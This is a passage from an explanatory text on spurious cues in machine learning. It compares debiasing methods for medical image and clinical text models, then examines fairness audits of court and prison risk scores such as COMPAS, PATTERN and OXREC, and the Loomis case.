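In the weighted data, the marker is equally common among ill and well patients, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-odds. The genuine sign still appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of well patients. The best predictor now follows the sign and is right for 80% of patients in every group, even at a hospital that uses the marker differently.

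The price is precision, because a few patients now carry much of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise average:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360

Subsampling is simpler but discards more data. It keeps the 50 patients in each rare group and a random 50 from each common group, leaving 200. Oversampling repeats each patient in the rare groups nine times, which discards nobody but makes training longer. When Fay and colleagues used oversampling to balance two cues in brain scans, the training set grew by 224%.

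Extra cues make the rare groups much smaller. Suppose a second marker were as strongly linked to the disease as the first, and independent of it among patients with the same diagnosis. Only five ill patients would have neither marker, and each would need a weight of 41.

A model may also keep relying on a cue after the data are balanced. A large network can memorise the 50 ill patients without a marker and still use the marker for everyone else. Once the loss on those 50 is close to zero, multiplying it by five has almost no effect on training.

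### Weighting in real images

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, tested weighting on two medical datasets. The tasks were to detect collapsed lungs in CheXpert X-rays, where the cue was medical devices, and skin cancer in photographs, where it was rulers. They trained a simple classifier on BiomedCLIP features, with and without weights.

| Classifier | X-rays, worst group | X-rays, average | Skin, worst group | Skin, average |
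|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Weighted | 71.0% | 80.0% | 58.6% | 74.8% |

Weighting clearly succeeded on the X-rays. It improved both figures because nearly all the training images of collapsed lungs showed a device and nearly all the others did not, while the test images were balanced.

In the skin result, most of the apparent large loss of average accuracy in exchange for a gain for the worst group probably has little to do with rulers. A classifier that called every lesion benign would average 98.2%. Rulers appeared in about 24% of the malignant training images and 13% of the benign ones, and the formula above would break that link with weights between about 0.5 and 1.2. Nadir and colleagues weighted each group by the inverse of its size, which also makes malignant lesions half of the weighted data. One malignant lesion with a ruler then counted for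 more than 100 benign lesions without one. Unless someone recalibrates it, a classifier trained this way will also greatly overstate the probability of cancer in a clinic where about 2% of lesions are malignant. It still ranked the lesions almost as well, with AUC falling from 0.863 to 0.835.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Weighting fixes the importance of each group before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts it during training. Its objective is

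minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the mean loss in group g. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains, the usual algorithm does not train on the worst group alone, which would be unstable. At each step it calculates the loss of every group, raises the weight of groups whose loss has been high, and updates the model on the weighted sum.

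In the worked example, this leads to the same rule as weighting, because no rule based on the marker and the sign can do better than 80% in all four groups at once. On real data it can also help a group that is difficult for some other reason, such as poor image quality.

Memorisation also weakens this method, because if a network fits every training image, no group has a high loss to correct. Developers therefore combine the method with strong regularisation, which keeps the network's weights small, and stop training early. They can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they choose. In the example, this term is three times as large for the groups of 50 as for the groups of 450.

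### Removing the cue from the features

Other methods try to keep the cue out of the features that the diagnosis depends on. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict the cue from the network's features. The adversary minimises its own loss, L_cue, while the rest of the network minimises

L_diagnosis − λ × L_cue

so it gains by making the adversary fail. The constant λ sets how much that matters.

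When the data are skewed, adversarial training can penalise a network for encoding the genuine sign. In the worked example, 370 of the 500 patients with the sign also have the marker, so even if the network encoded only the sign, an adversary could guess the marker correctly for 74% of patients. In the weighted data the adversary would be right only 50% of the time and the penalty would disappear, which is a good reason to balance the data first.

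Disentanglement methods divide the features into two parts. One part, z₁, predicts the diagnosis, and the other, z₂, predicts the cue. Training minimises

L_diagnosis + L_cue + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Müller and Berens compared three choices of D in their February 2026 benchmark:

- Distance correlation is high if patients who are close together in z₁ also tend to be close together in z₂, and zero only if the two parts are independent.
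- Mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. Estimating it requires training another network alongside the first, which is slow.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how different the distributions of z₁ and z₂ are.

Networks were trained to detect pleural effusion on X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue, and drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with an artificial noise filter as the cue. The cue matched the label in 95% of training images. The table gives AUCs on test images where the correlation between cue and label was absent or reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features used to diagnose effusion; the ideal is 50%.

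| Method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, reversed | Sex predicted | Minutes to train (effusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing (oversampling) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
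| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best method. The rebalanced network still encoded sex more strongly than the best disentangled ones, but its AUC was about the same, so it apparently relied on that information very little. The case for doing more than rebalancing is stronger on the eye scans, where the noise filter could still be identified from the rebalanced network's diagnostic features 80% of the time. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 55% and raised the AUC on reversed data from 0.90 to 0.98. The 0.90 is an average over five runs that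 varied widely, so the true gain in AUC could be smaller.

Penalizing distance correlation did little for the X-rays until the researchers balanced the data. One likely reason is that the label and cue are dependent in skewed data. In the 1,000 patients, they share 0.53 bits of information. Features that captured both perfectly would have to share at least as much, so the penalty would conflict with accurate prediction. That does not explain why mutual information worked without rebalancing.

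Maximum mean discrepancy did worst, which Müller and Berens suggest may be due to its sensitivity to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂ rather than measuring their dependence, so it is zero whenever the distributions match, even if z₁ is an exact copy of z₂. On the handwritten digits in the same benchmark, the rebalanced version encoded the cue almost perfectly in the features meant to exclude it (98%, against 80% after ordinary training).

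Müller and Berens controlled one known cue at a time. MIMM-X, the method that Fay and colleagues developed, handles several. It gives each cue its own part of the features and penalises the mutual information between the diagnostic part and all the cue parts together. These are its accuracies with two cues, each matching the label in 90% of training images:

| Task and method | Same correlations as training | Balanced | Reversed |
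|---|---|---|---|
| Age group from brain scans: ordinary | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Effusion from X-rays: ordinary | 82.6% | 64.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebalancing | 77.7% | 76.4% | 70.3% |
| MIMM-X | 86.3% | 76.5% | 70.4% |

Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X's accuracy on brain scans changes little when the correlations change. A hospital would probably still prefer rebalancing for these scans, because it was more accurate on two of the three sets and less than a point behind on the third. On X-rays the two methods were level, except that MIMM-X did much better where the training correlations persisted. An earlier version that removed one cue at a time scored 45.7% on the brain scans with reversed correlations, presumably because the network could still use the other cue.

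MIMM-X also depends on two schemes that adjust how much the tasks and cues count during training. Without both of them, its accuracy on the brain scans was about 50%, no better than guessing.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a marker may still have learned to recognise the disease, as a feature to which its last layer gives too little weight. Last-layer retraining takes advantage of this:

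1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Assemble a small dataset with equal numbers from every group, preferably of images that the network has not seen.
4. Retrain the last layer on it.

Last-layer retraining is fast, and only the small, balanced dataset used for it needs cue labels. But the rarest group limits that dataset's size. The reproducibility study deliberately used tiny datasets in which a rare group had eight training images, so with four groups the last layer had 32 images to learn from. The study reused images from the original training set so that every method had the same data, which probably made last-layer retraining perform worse than it would have with new images.

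Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the most consistently good results in that study. An image generator edits a training image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the edited image shows the other class. If it does not, the edit must have changed a spurious cue, and the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. This can provide examples of a rare group that had none. In the experiments, though, the expert was a model trained on balanced data. A developer who had such a model would hardly need the method, so in practice a human expert would have to judge the edits one by one.

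In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect heart failure on data skewed towards older patients. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia on data without that skew, froze its features, and then trained only a new last layer on the heart failure data. On test patients without the skew, the AUC was 0.84 (margin of error 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) after ordinary training. The test set was small and the margins of error were wide. The method works without a record of the cue, but it needs a related diagnosis whose training data are free of it.

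### Learning from a specialist teacher

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher on a small set of images that did not contain the cue. The student learned from the much larger skewed set by minimising

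L_diagnosis + Σ KL(student's prediction at layer i ‖ teacher's prediction at layer i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers attached a small classifier to a middle layer to get a prediction from it.

They added artificial cues to CheXpert images of collapsed lungs and measured the difference in detection rate between ill patients whose images fitted the training pattern and ill patients whose images did not. A value of 1 means that the network found all of the first and none of the second. In these results the cue matched the label in 95% of the student's images:

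| Method | Noise over the whole image | Square in a fixed place | Square in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Just Train Twice trains one model, treats the examples that model misclassifies as probable members of the rare groups, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model.

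The teacher's advantage is large, but the comparison favours it. It learned from clean images amounting to a fifth of the original training set, and the researchers ran the rival methods with recommended settings instead of tuning them. Last-layer retraining on the same clean images would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not test it.

When the cue matched the label in every image, a student that imitated only the teacher's final answer had gaps of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.42 for the three cues. The gaps were 0.38, 0.08 and 0.03 when the student also imitated five middle layers. Weighting is impossible when the cue always matches the label, because the rare groups are empty.

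The teacher needs few images, but they have to be clean. With 56 skin photographs, it substantially reduced the student's bias. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in 5% of the teacher's images of ill patients, the student became noticeably worse. The square did less harm when it was in random places, which makes it harder to learn. Whoever selects the images should therefore look first for the most obvious cues, though a cue that nobody knows about will probably be in the teacher's images too.

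### Masking and cropping

If a cue is in a known place, separate from the evidence, like the surgical ink around a mole, a developer can cut it out. This fails when traces of the cue are spread throughout an X-ray or a judge's account of the facts.

Random masking can be used without knowing where the cue is. In the same experiments by Boland and colleagues, covering random patches of the training images did almost nothing to counter the noise or the fixed square. Replacing patches with pieces of other images worked better for squares, reducing the gap from 0.91 to 0.33 for the fixed square and from 0.79 to 0.14 for the randomly placed one, but it also failed against noise. Either technique may hide a small sign of disease.

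### Working without cue labels

The methods differ greatly in what someone has to record or check beforehand.

| Method | What it needs to know about the cue |
|---|---|
| Weighting, resampling | The cue label of every training image |
| Group DRO | The cue label of every training and validation image |
| Adversarial training, disentanglement | The cue label of every training image |
| Last-layer retraining | Cue labels for a small balanced set |
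| Specialist teacher | A small set that somebody has checked is free of the cue |
| Just Train Twice | No cue labels for the training images |

Developers can estimate missing labels for whether an image contains a cue. Nadir and colleagues had people label 40 images per dataset, ten from each group, and averaged the features of images with and without the cue separately. They then gave each remaining image the label of the nearer average. This worked well for devices on X-rays (AUC 0.97) and less well for rulers in skin photographs (AUC 0.81).

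SpurCon, the researchers' own training method, used the estimated labels to train the model to represent images similarly when they shared a patient and a diagnosis but differed in the cue. It raised worst-group accuracy to 73.0% on the X-rays and 65.0% on the skin photographs, modestly above weighting. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the estimated ruler labels, worst-group accuracy on the skin photographs fell to 54.7%, below what weighting had achieved without the added errors.

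Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on the X-rays, compared with 71.0% for weighting with estimated labels. Some of this gap may be due to pre-training rather than the labels, because Just Train Twice used a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, while the weighted classifier used features from a medical model.

The reproducibility study clustered heat maps to obtain cue labels. The clustering worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups, and some usable clusters appeared only after researchers who already knew the cue had tuned the method extensively.

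Cue labels matter for choosing a model as well as for training it. Each rare group in the study's smaller datasets had two validation images, so a model's measured accuracy in that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to tune any of these methods sensibly.

Some methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, look for rules that hold across several hospitals. They require each image to be labelled with its source instead of the cue it contains. A later section discusses them.

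### Steering a clinical text classifier

A hospital that uses a language model usually cannot rebalance the model's training data. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) proposes a correction that requires neither retraining nor cue labels. The task was to decide whether a discharge summary showed each of 16 diseases. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, changed its answer in 25.1% of cases when the researchers swapped the patient's gender in the prompt, although gender was irrelevant to all 16 questions.

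The method converts the model's internal state at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no", and calculates the margin m between them. It then compares an early layer with the last one:

1. If the two layers favour different answers, leave the model's answer alone.
2. If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, push towards the early preference: e = m_early.
3. If they agree on "yes" but the margin has not grown enough, push against it: e = −m_early.
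4. Otherwise leave the answer alone.

For the answers it pushes, the method changes the final margin from m to m + 2αe, where α sets the strength.

This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Correct answers were far more common than errors, so the net gain was 201 answers out of roughly 17,000. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct answers wrong.

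The share of answers that changed with gender fell modestly, from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell much more for high blood pressure (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%), but rose by more than three points for high triglycerides and for poor circulation in the leg veins. The results were better on the drug-use task from an earlier section, where the share of answers that depended on mentions of alcohol or smoking fell from 31.7% to 16.8%.

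Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones respond the same way. A hospital would need some notes with known diagnoses to set the strength and the threshold.

### What removal costs

Removing a cue can lower accuracy wherever the cue still predicts the outcome. Accuracy falls by ten points in the worked example, and on the brain scans it fell by 4.5 points with rebalancing and 12.1 with MIMM-X. That loss is acceptable if the cue is a hospital's marker, but Jabbour and colleagues point out that a model may do better by keeping a real risk factor such as age.

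Removing a cue can also weaken a genuine sign. Some methods find the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the cue and delete it from the features of every image. The genuine sign keeps a share of its strength equal to the sine of the angle between its direction and the cue's, so it is unaffected at 90 degrees and loses half its strength at 30 degrees.

The reproducibility study includes a dataset where such an overlap seems likely. The task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle, the structure that holds an egg, has begun to grow. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, and the spurious cue is size. In the dataset, 80% of the growing follicles are large and 83% of the others are small. But extra cell layers also make a follicle larger, so removing everything related to size would probably remove some of the evidence about the layers.

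## Fairness audits of court risk scores

A court risk score estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again or miss a hearing. Many of these scores are simple weighted sums, which are far easier to understand than an image classifier, but their inputs can still be misleading cues and their labels have serious faults.

The best-known score, COMPAS, comes from the US company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software combines some of the answers with their criminal records. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of COMPAS's 137 items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score, although critics often describe them all as inputs. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the violence score uses age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking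 supervision rules, and problems with work and education. Race is not an input. The software adds up the weighted inputs, compares the total with those of a reference population, and reports a number from 1 (lowest risk) to 10.

A court risk score can rate a young person with a minor record as higher risk than an older person with a serious one. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes an 18-year-old woman with four juvenile misdemeanours who scored 8 and a 41-year-old man with two armed robberies who scored 3. Only the man committed another crime in the next two years. She was Black and he was white, but age probably explains much of the difference between their scores.

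*Machine Bias* was an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. At the time, Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS to help set bail, and judges in nine states received some kind of risk score at sentencing.

### Error rates in Broward County

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked for new arrests over the following two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes a starting sample of more than 10,000 defendants. The two-year file, which *Predicting Crime* uses to replicate the analysis, contains 7,214. The reporters counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of a new arrest.

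| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a new arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score.

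equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and the last row of the table supports its case. A flagged Black defendant was about as likely to have a new arrest as a flagged white one, and in fact slightly more likely.

Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses included people with less than two years of follow-up, and that this made COMPAS look less accurate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the analysis used Cox regression, which accounts for the length of follow-up.

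Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake. Among people with less than two years of follow-up after their COMPAS score, ProPublica kept those who had been re-arrested and dropped those who had not. Correcting this lowered the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, along with the re-arrest rate among flagged people. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after this correction.

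Most of the debate was about differences between Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) studied Hispanic defendants in a large pretrial dataset and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and the developer measured different things, and simple arithmetic links them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.

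The formula can be derived by counting people in a group of N, of whom pN are arrested again. The score flags (1 − FNR) × pN of those people. For every correctly flagged person, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who are not arrested again gives the false positive rate.

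Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two populations of 1,000 people, and only the base rates differ.

| Base rate | New arrest | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | No new arrest | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 700 | 0.17 |

The score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both populations and misses the same share of people with a new arrest, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first population. To lower that rate to 0.17 without changing the PPV, the score would have to miss 74% of the people with a new arrest in that population.

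Chouldechova (2017) derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores without a cutoff in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score is calibrated in two populations, its average among people with a new arrest and its average among people without one cannot both be the same across the populations, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

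The difference in base rates accounts for roughly 15 of the 21 percentage points between Black and white defendants' false positive rates in Broward County. If white defendants had had the Black defendants' base rate but kept their own positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 23.5%. This estimate is rough because PPV and FNR also tend to change when a population's risk changes and the cutoff doesn't.

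The formula does not make the gap harmless, because a Black defendant who would not have reoffended still had a higher chance of a score that counted against him. The formula also does not test the base rates it uses, which came from arrest records.

### When police records are the answer key

The developers and auditors of COMPAS wanted to know who would commit another crime, but they could only observe who was arrested again. Suppose 40% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police arrest half of them in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the re-arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model trained on those arrests will learn to assign twice the risk to people from the first neighbourhood, although people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

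The number of prior arrests depends on policing as well as on crimes committed. If police make an arrest for half of crimes in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, someone who has committed four crimes would have two arrests on average in the first and one in the second. Age at first arrest can also mislead, since a teenager who shoplifts where police patrol heavily is likely to get a record sooner than one who shoplifts elsewhere.

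An audit that uses re-arrest as the correct answer cannot detect how arrest records distort the picture of who reoffends. If 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% are re-arrested, the model would count as well calibrated despite that distortion. The distortion is probably smaller for serious violence, which victims often report, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them. Health-care cost has a similar weakness as a label for illness.

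### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Another fault is that the data show whether released defendants committed new crimes, but not whether jailed defendants would have done so if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem in a paper of that name. It can be worse than having a smaller sample, because judges decide whom to release partly on information missing from the dataset.

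In this hypothetical example, the judge knows whether a defendant has a supportive family, but the dataset records only whether the defendant was first arrested early or late in life.

| First arrest | Supportive family | Defendants | Risk of a new arrest if free | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes | 50 | 20% | Release |
| Early | No | 50 | 60% | Detain |
| Late | Yes | 50 | 10% | Release |
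| Late | No | 50 | 40% | Release |

Among released defendants, the re-arrest rate is 20% after an early first arrest and 25% after a late one. A model trained on these defendants would learn that an early first arrest lowers the risk. If the judge had released everyone, the rates would have been 40% and 25%. This resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, where hospital care made a dangerous condition look protective. Prior arrests or neighbourhood could mislead a model in the same way if judges released only the most promising of the defendants who had long records or came from a particular area.

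Researchers can partly check for this where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and those defendants' outcomes supply some of the missing data. This method reveals little about defendants whom every judge would detain.

### A federal score that means different things

The US federal prison system has used its own score, PATTERN, since January 2020. It adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and completed courses. Men and women have separate versions, each with one score for any new arrest and another for violent arrests. Eligible prisoners in the two lowest risk categories on both scores can earn five extra days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, so a false positive can keep someone in prison longer.

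The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Nearly everyone released that year was included, apart from people whom another authority was waiting to detain, some who had entered prison many years earlier, and those who died. The reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records, so PATTERN itself could not have changed the outcomes. (A later section covers predictions that change later data.)

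The AUC for predicting a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women. The results by race and ethnicity are for men, with those rated medium or high risk counted as flagged.

| Men | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV | New arrests compared with white men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
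| Black | 50.0% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72.4% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 27.7% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

PATTERN's false positive gap between Black and white men is about as large as the one in Broward County, but the COMPAS developer's defence, that the gap results from different base rates, explains much less of it. If white men had the Black men's base rate but kept their own positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rate would be about 25%, which accounts for only about 6 of the 22 percentage points. PATTERN also overestimates Black men's risk relative to white men's, so the same score corresponds to different levels of risk for the two groups.

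The last column is a better guide to this kind of bias than the false positive rate. Black and Native American men have the same false positive rate, yet PATTERN overestimates risk for Black men and underestimates it for Native American men, compared with white men. On the violence score, Black men again have a higher false positive rate than white men (47% against 29%), but at the same score they are 4.9 points more likely to have a violent arrest. The score therefore underestimates their risk compared with white men, the opposite of what a reader would infer from the false positive rates alone.

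Black women had a slightly higher false positive rate than white women (13% against 11%). A higher base rate cannot explain this, because a smaller share of Black women had new arrests (26.6% against 34.2%). At the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely than white women to have a new arrest, up from 6.9 points in the previous year's review.

All these comparisons use arrests to measure reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the overestimates are larger than they look, and the apparent underestimate of violence may partly result from those extra arrests. The National Institute of Justice says its leading concern about PATTERN is that the same score does not mean the same thing for every group. In September 2023, the prison service began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a label based on convictions, but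 the 2024 review gave no date for it.

### Probation scores in England and the Netherlands

England and Wales already use convictions as the label. Their Offender Assessment System (OASys) includes several scores for different kinds of reoffending. According to Computer Weekly, staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, and the database held more than seven million scores. The scores inform the reports courts receive before sentencing, although Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) stress in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* that they are never the only basis for a decision.

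A conviction is a stricter label than an arrest because it excludes cases that fail in court, but it still requires police to notice the crime first. *UK*, an article by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, quotes an official explaining that the developers take information from the Police National Computer and then use the same database to see who reoffended. Two legal scholars warn in the article that racially biased policing could affect the predictions.

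The Ministry of Justice tested its own risk scores in *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), using data on people who were in the prison and probation system in 2018. Most of the scores were well calibrated across all offenders, but the two for sexual reoffending underestimated it, one by a very large margin. The ministry has since updated them.

However, good calibration across all offenders is weak evidence of fairness. If a score predicts 30% for everyone, and the true rates in two equally large populations are 20% and 40%, it is perfectly calibrated overall but too high for the first population and too low for the second. An official compendium of OASys research had already reported in 2015 that the scores predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders.

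In a February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate concluded that the probation service had used the risk score OXREC incorrectly ever since introducing it in 2018. OXREC uses 13 characteristics to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years. Probation staff used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgement matched its risk category in 78% of cases.

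The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and entered the wrong weight for drug problems. The software also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. The inspectorate ran every combination of inputs through the faulty and the corrected versions. For general reoffending, the risk category was too low for 14.4% of the combinations and too high for 6.7%. These are shares of possible inputs, so the share of real defendants with a wrong category could be higher or lower.

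Even without the software errors, OXREC would have been a poor fit for the Netherlands. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch staff also apply it to unconvicted suspects. The AUC fell from 0.75 in the Swedish data to 0.68 in a Dutch validation. The developers responded by lowering everyone's predicted risk but kept the Swedish weights. The Dutch version also defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, having a job meant paid work in Sweden, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children.

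The inspectorate also examined three scores for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. It found no programming errors in them, but the probation service had no evidence that two of the three had been validated on a Dutch population.

The original OXREC used migration background as an input. To avoid direct discrimination, the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of that item's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. It still uses neighbourhood and income, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely proxies for race or nationality. The probation service replied that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate argued that such a small effect makes it hard to justify keeping the item.

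The inspectorate recommends retraining OXREC regularly. This would help with the outdated weights but could worsen the proxy problem. If migration background predicts convictions in the Dutch data and developers leave it out, a retrained model may rely more on neighbourhood and income as proxies for it, just as a model could still learn part of the asthma pattern from wheezing.

### Which cue caused the gap?

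The Dutch inspectors identified suspicious cues but reported no error rates by ethnicity. The American audits measured error rates by race, but those rates cannot show what caused a gap between groups. In the Broward County data, a model that uses only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so the same gap could come from age, prior arrests, a biased label or some mixture.

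ProPublica also ran a regression that accounted for criminal history, later arrests, age and sex, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This result does not identify the cue either, because COMPAS uses inputs that the regression left out, and the regression may not have captured how the score uses age.

PATTERN's points are public, so the racial gap in its scores can be traced to particular items. On the men's score for any new arrest, Black men averaged 42.8 points at their last assessment and white men 29.8. Multiplying each item's points by the share of men in each group who received them shows that criminal history accounts for about 6.6 points of the 13-point difference, age for about 4.1, and the other 12 items together for only about 2.3. Black men leaving prison were younger on average, and far fewer of them had little or no criminal history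 (12.1%, against 33.2% of white men).

This calculation explains the difference in scores, but it does not show that criminal history is a spurious cue. A long record may reflect more crime, more policing or both. To separate them, researchers would need evidence of offending that does not depend on arrests, such as confidential surveys. They would then have to retrain the score without the suspected cue and check whether the errors changed.

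A more readable model would make audits easier. Setchi and colleagues, who studied 274,811 people in England and Wales, recommend considering Explainable Boosting Machines for future scores. An auditor could plot the effect of each input in these models, which are the same kind that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

### A score the defendant cannot check

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score when its developer kept the weights secret, that the score described people like him rather than him personally, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

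The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and public records for mistakes, that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each score to come with a written warning that, among other things, the weights are secret and some studies have raised questions about the treatment of minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

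Checking the inputs is useful because many Broward County defendants had low scores despite long criminal histories, which suggests errors in the records. But a defendant who finds a wrong entry cannot calculate how much it changed the score. Defendants also cannot show that a correct entry, such as an early first arrest, was given too much weight.

Publishing the formula would help, but the OXREC case shows that it is not enough. OXREC's formula was public, and Dutch courts cited its results in at least 97 published judgments. But staff could not see the weights in their own software, and the swapped formulas went uncorrected for about seven years, until inspectors examined the code.

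## Fairness audits of hospital tools, and what the law requires

Health-care cost is a flawed label for illness, much as re-arrest is for crime. But many US health systems have used tools that predict cost to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one of the largest such tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

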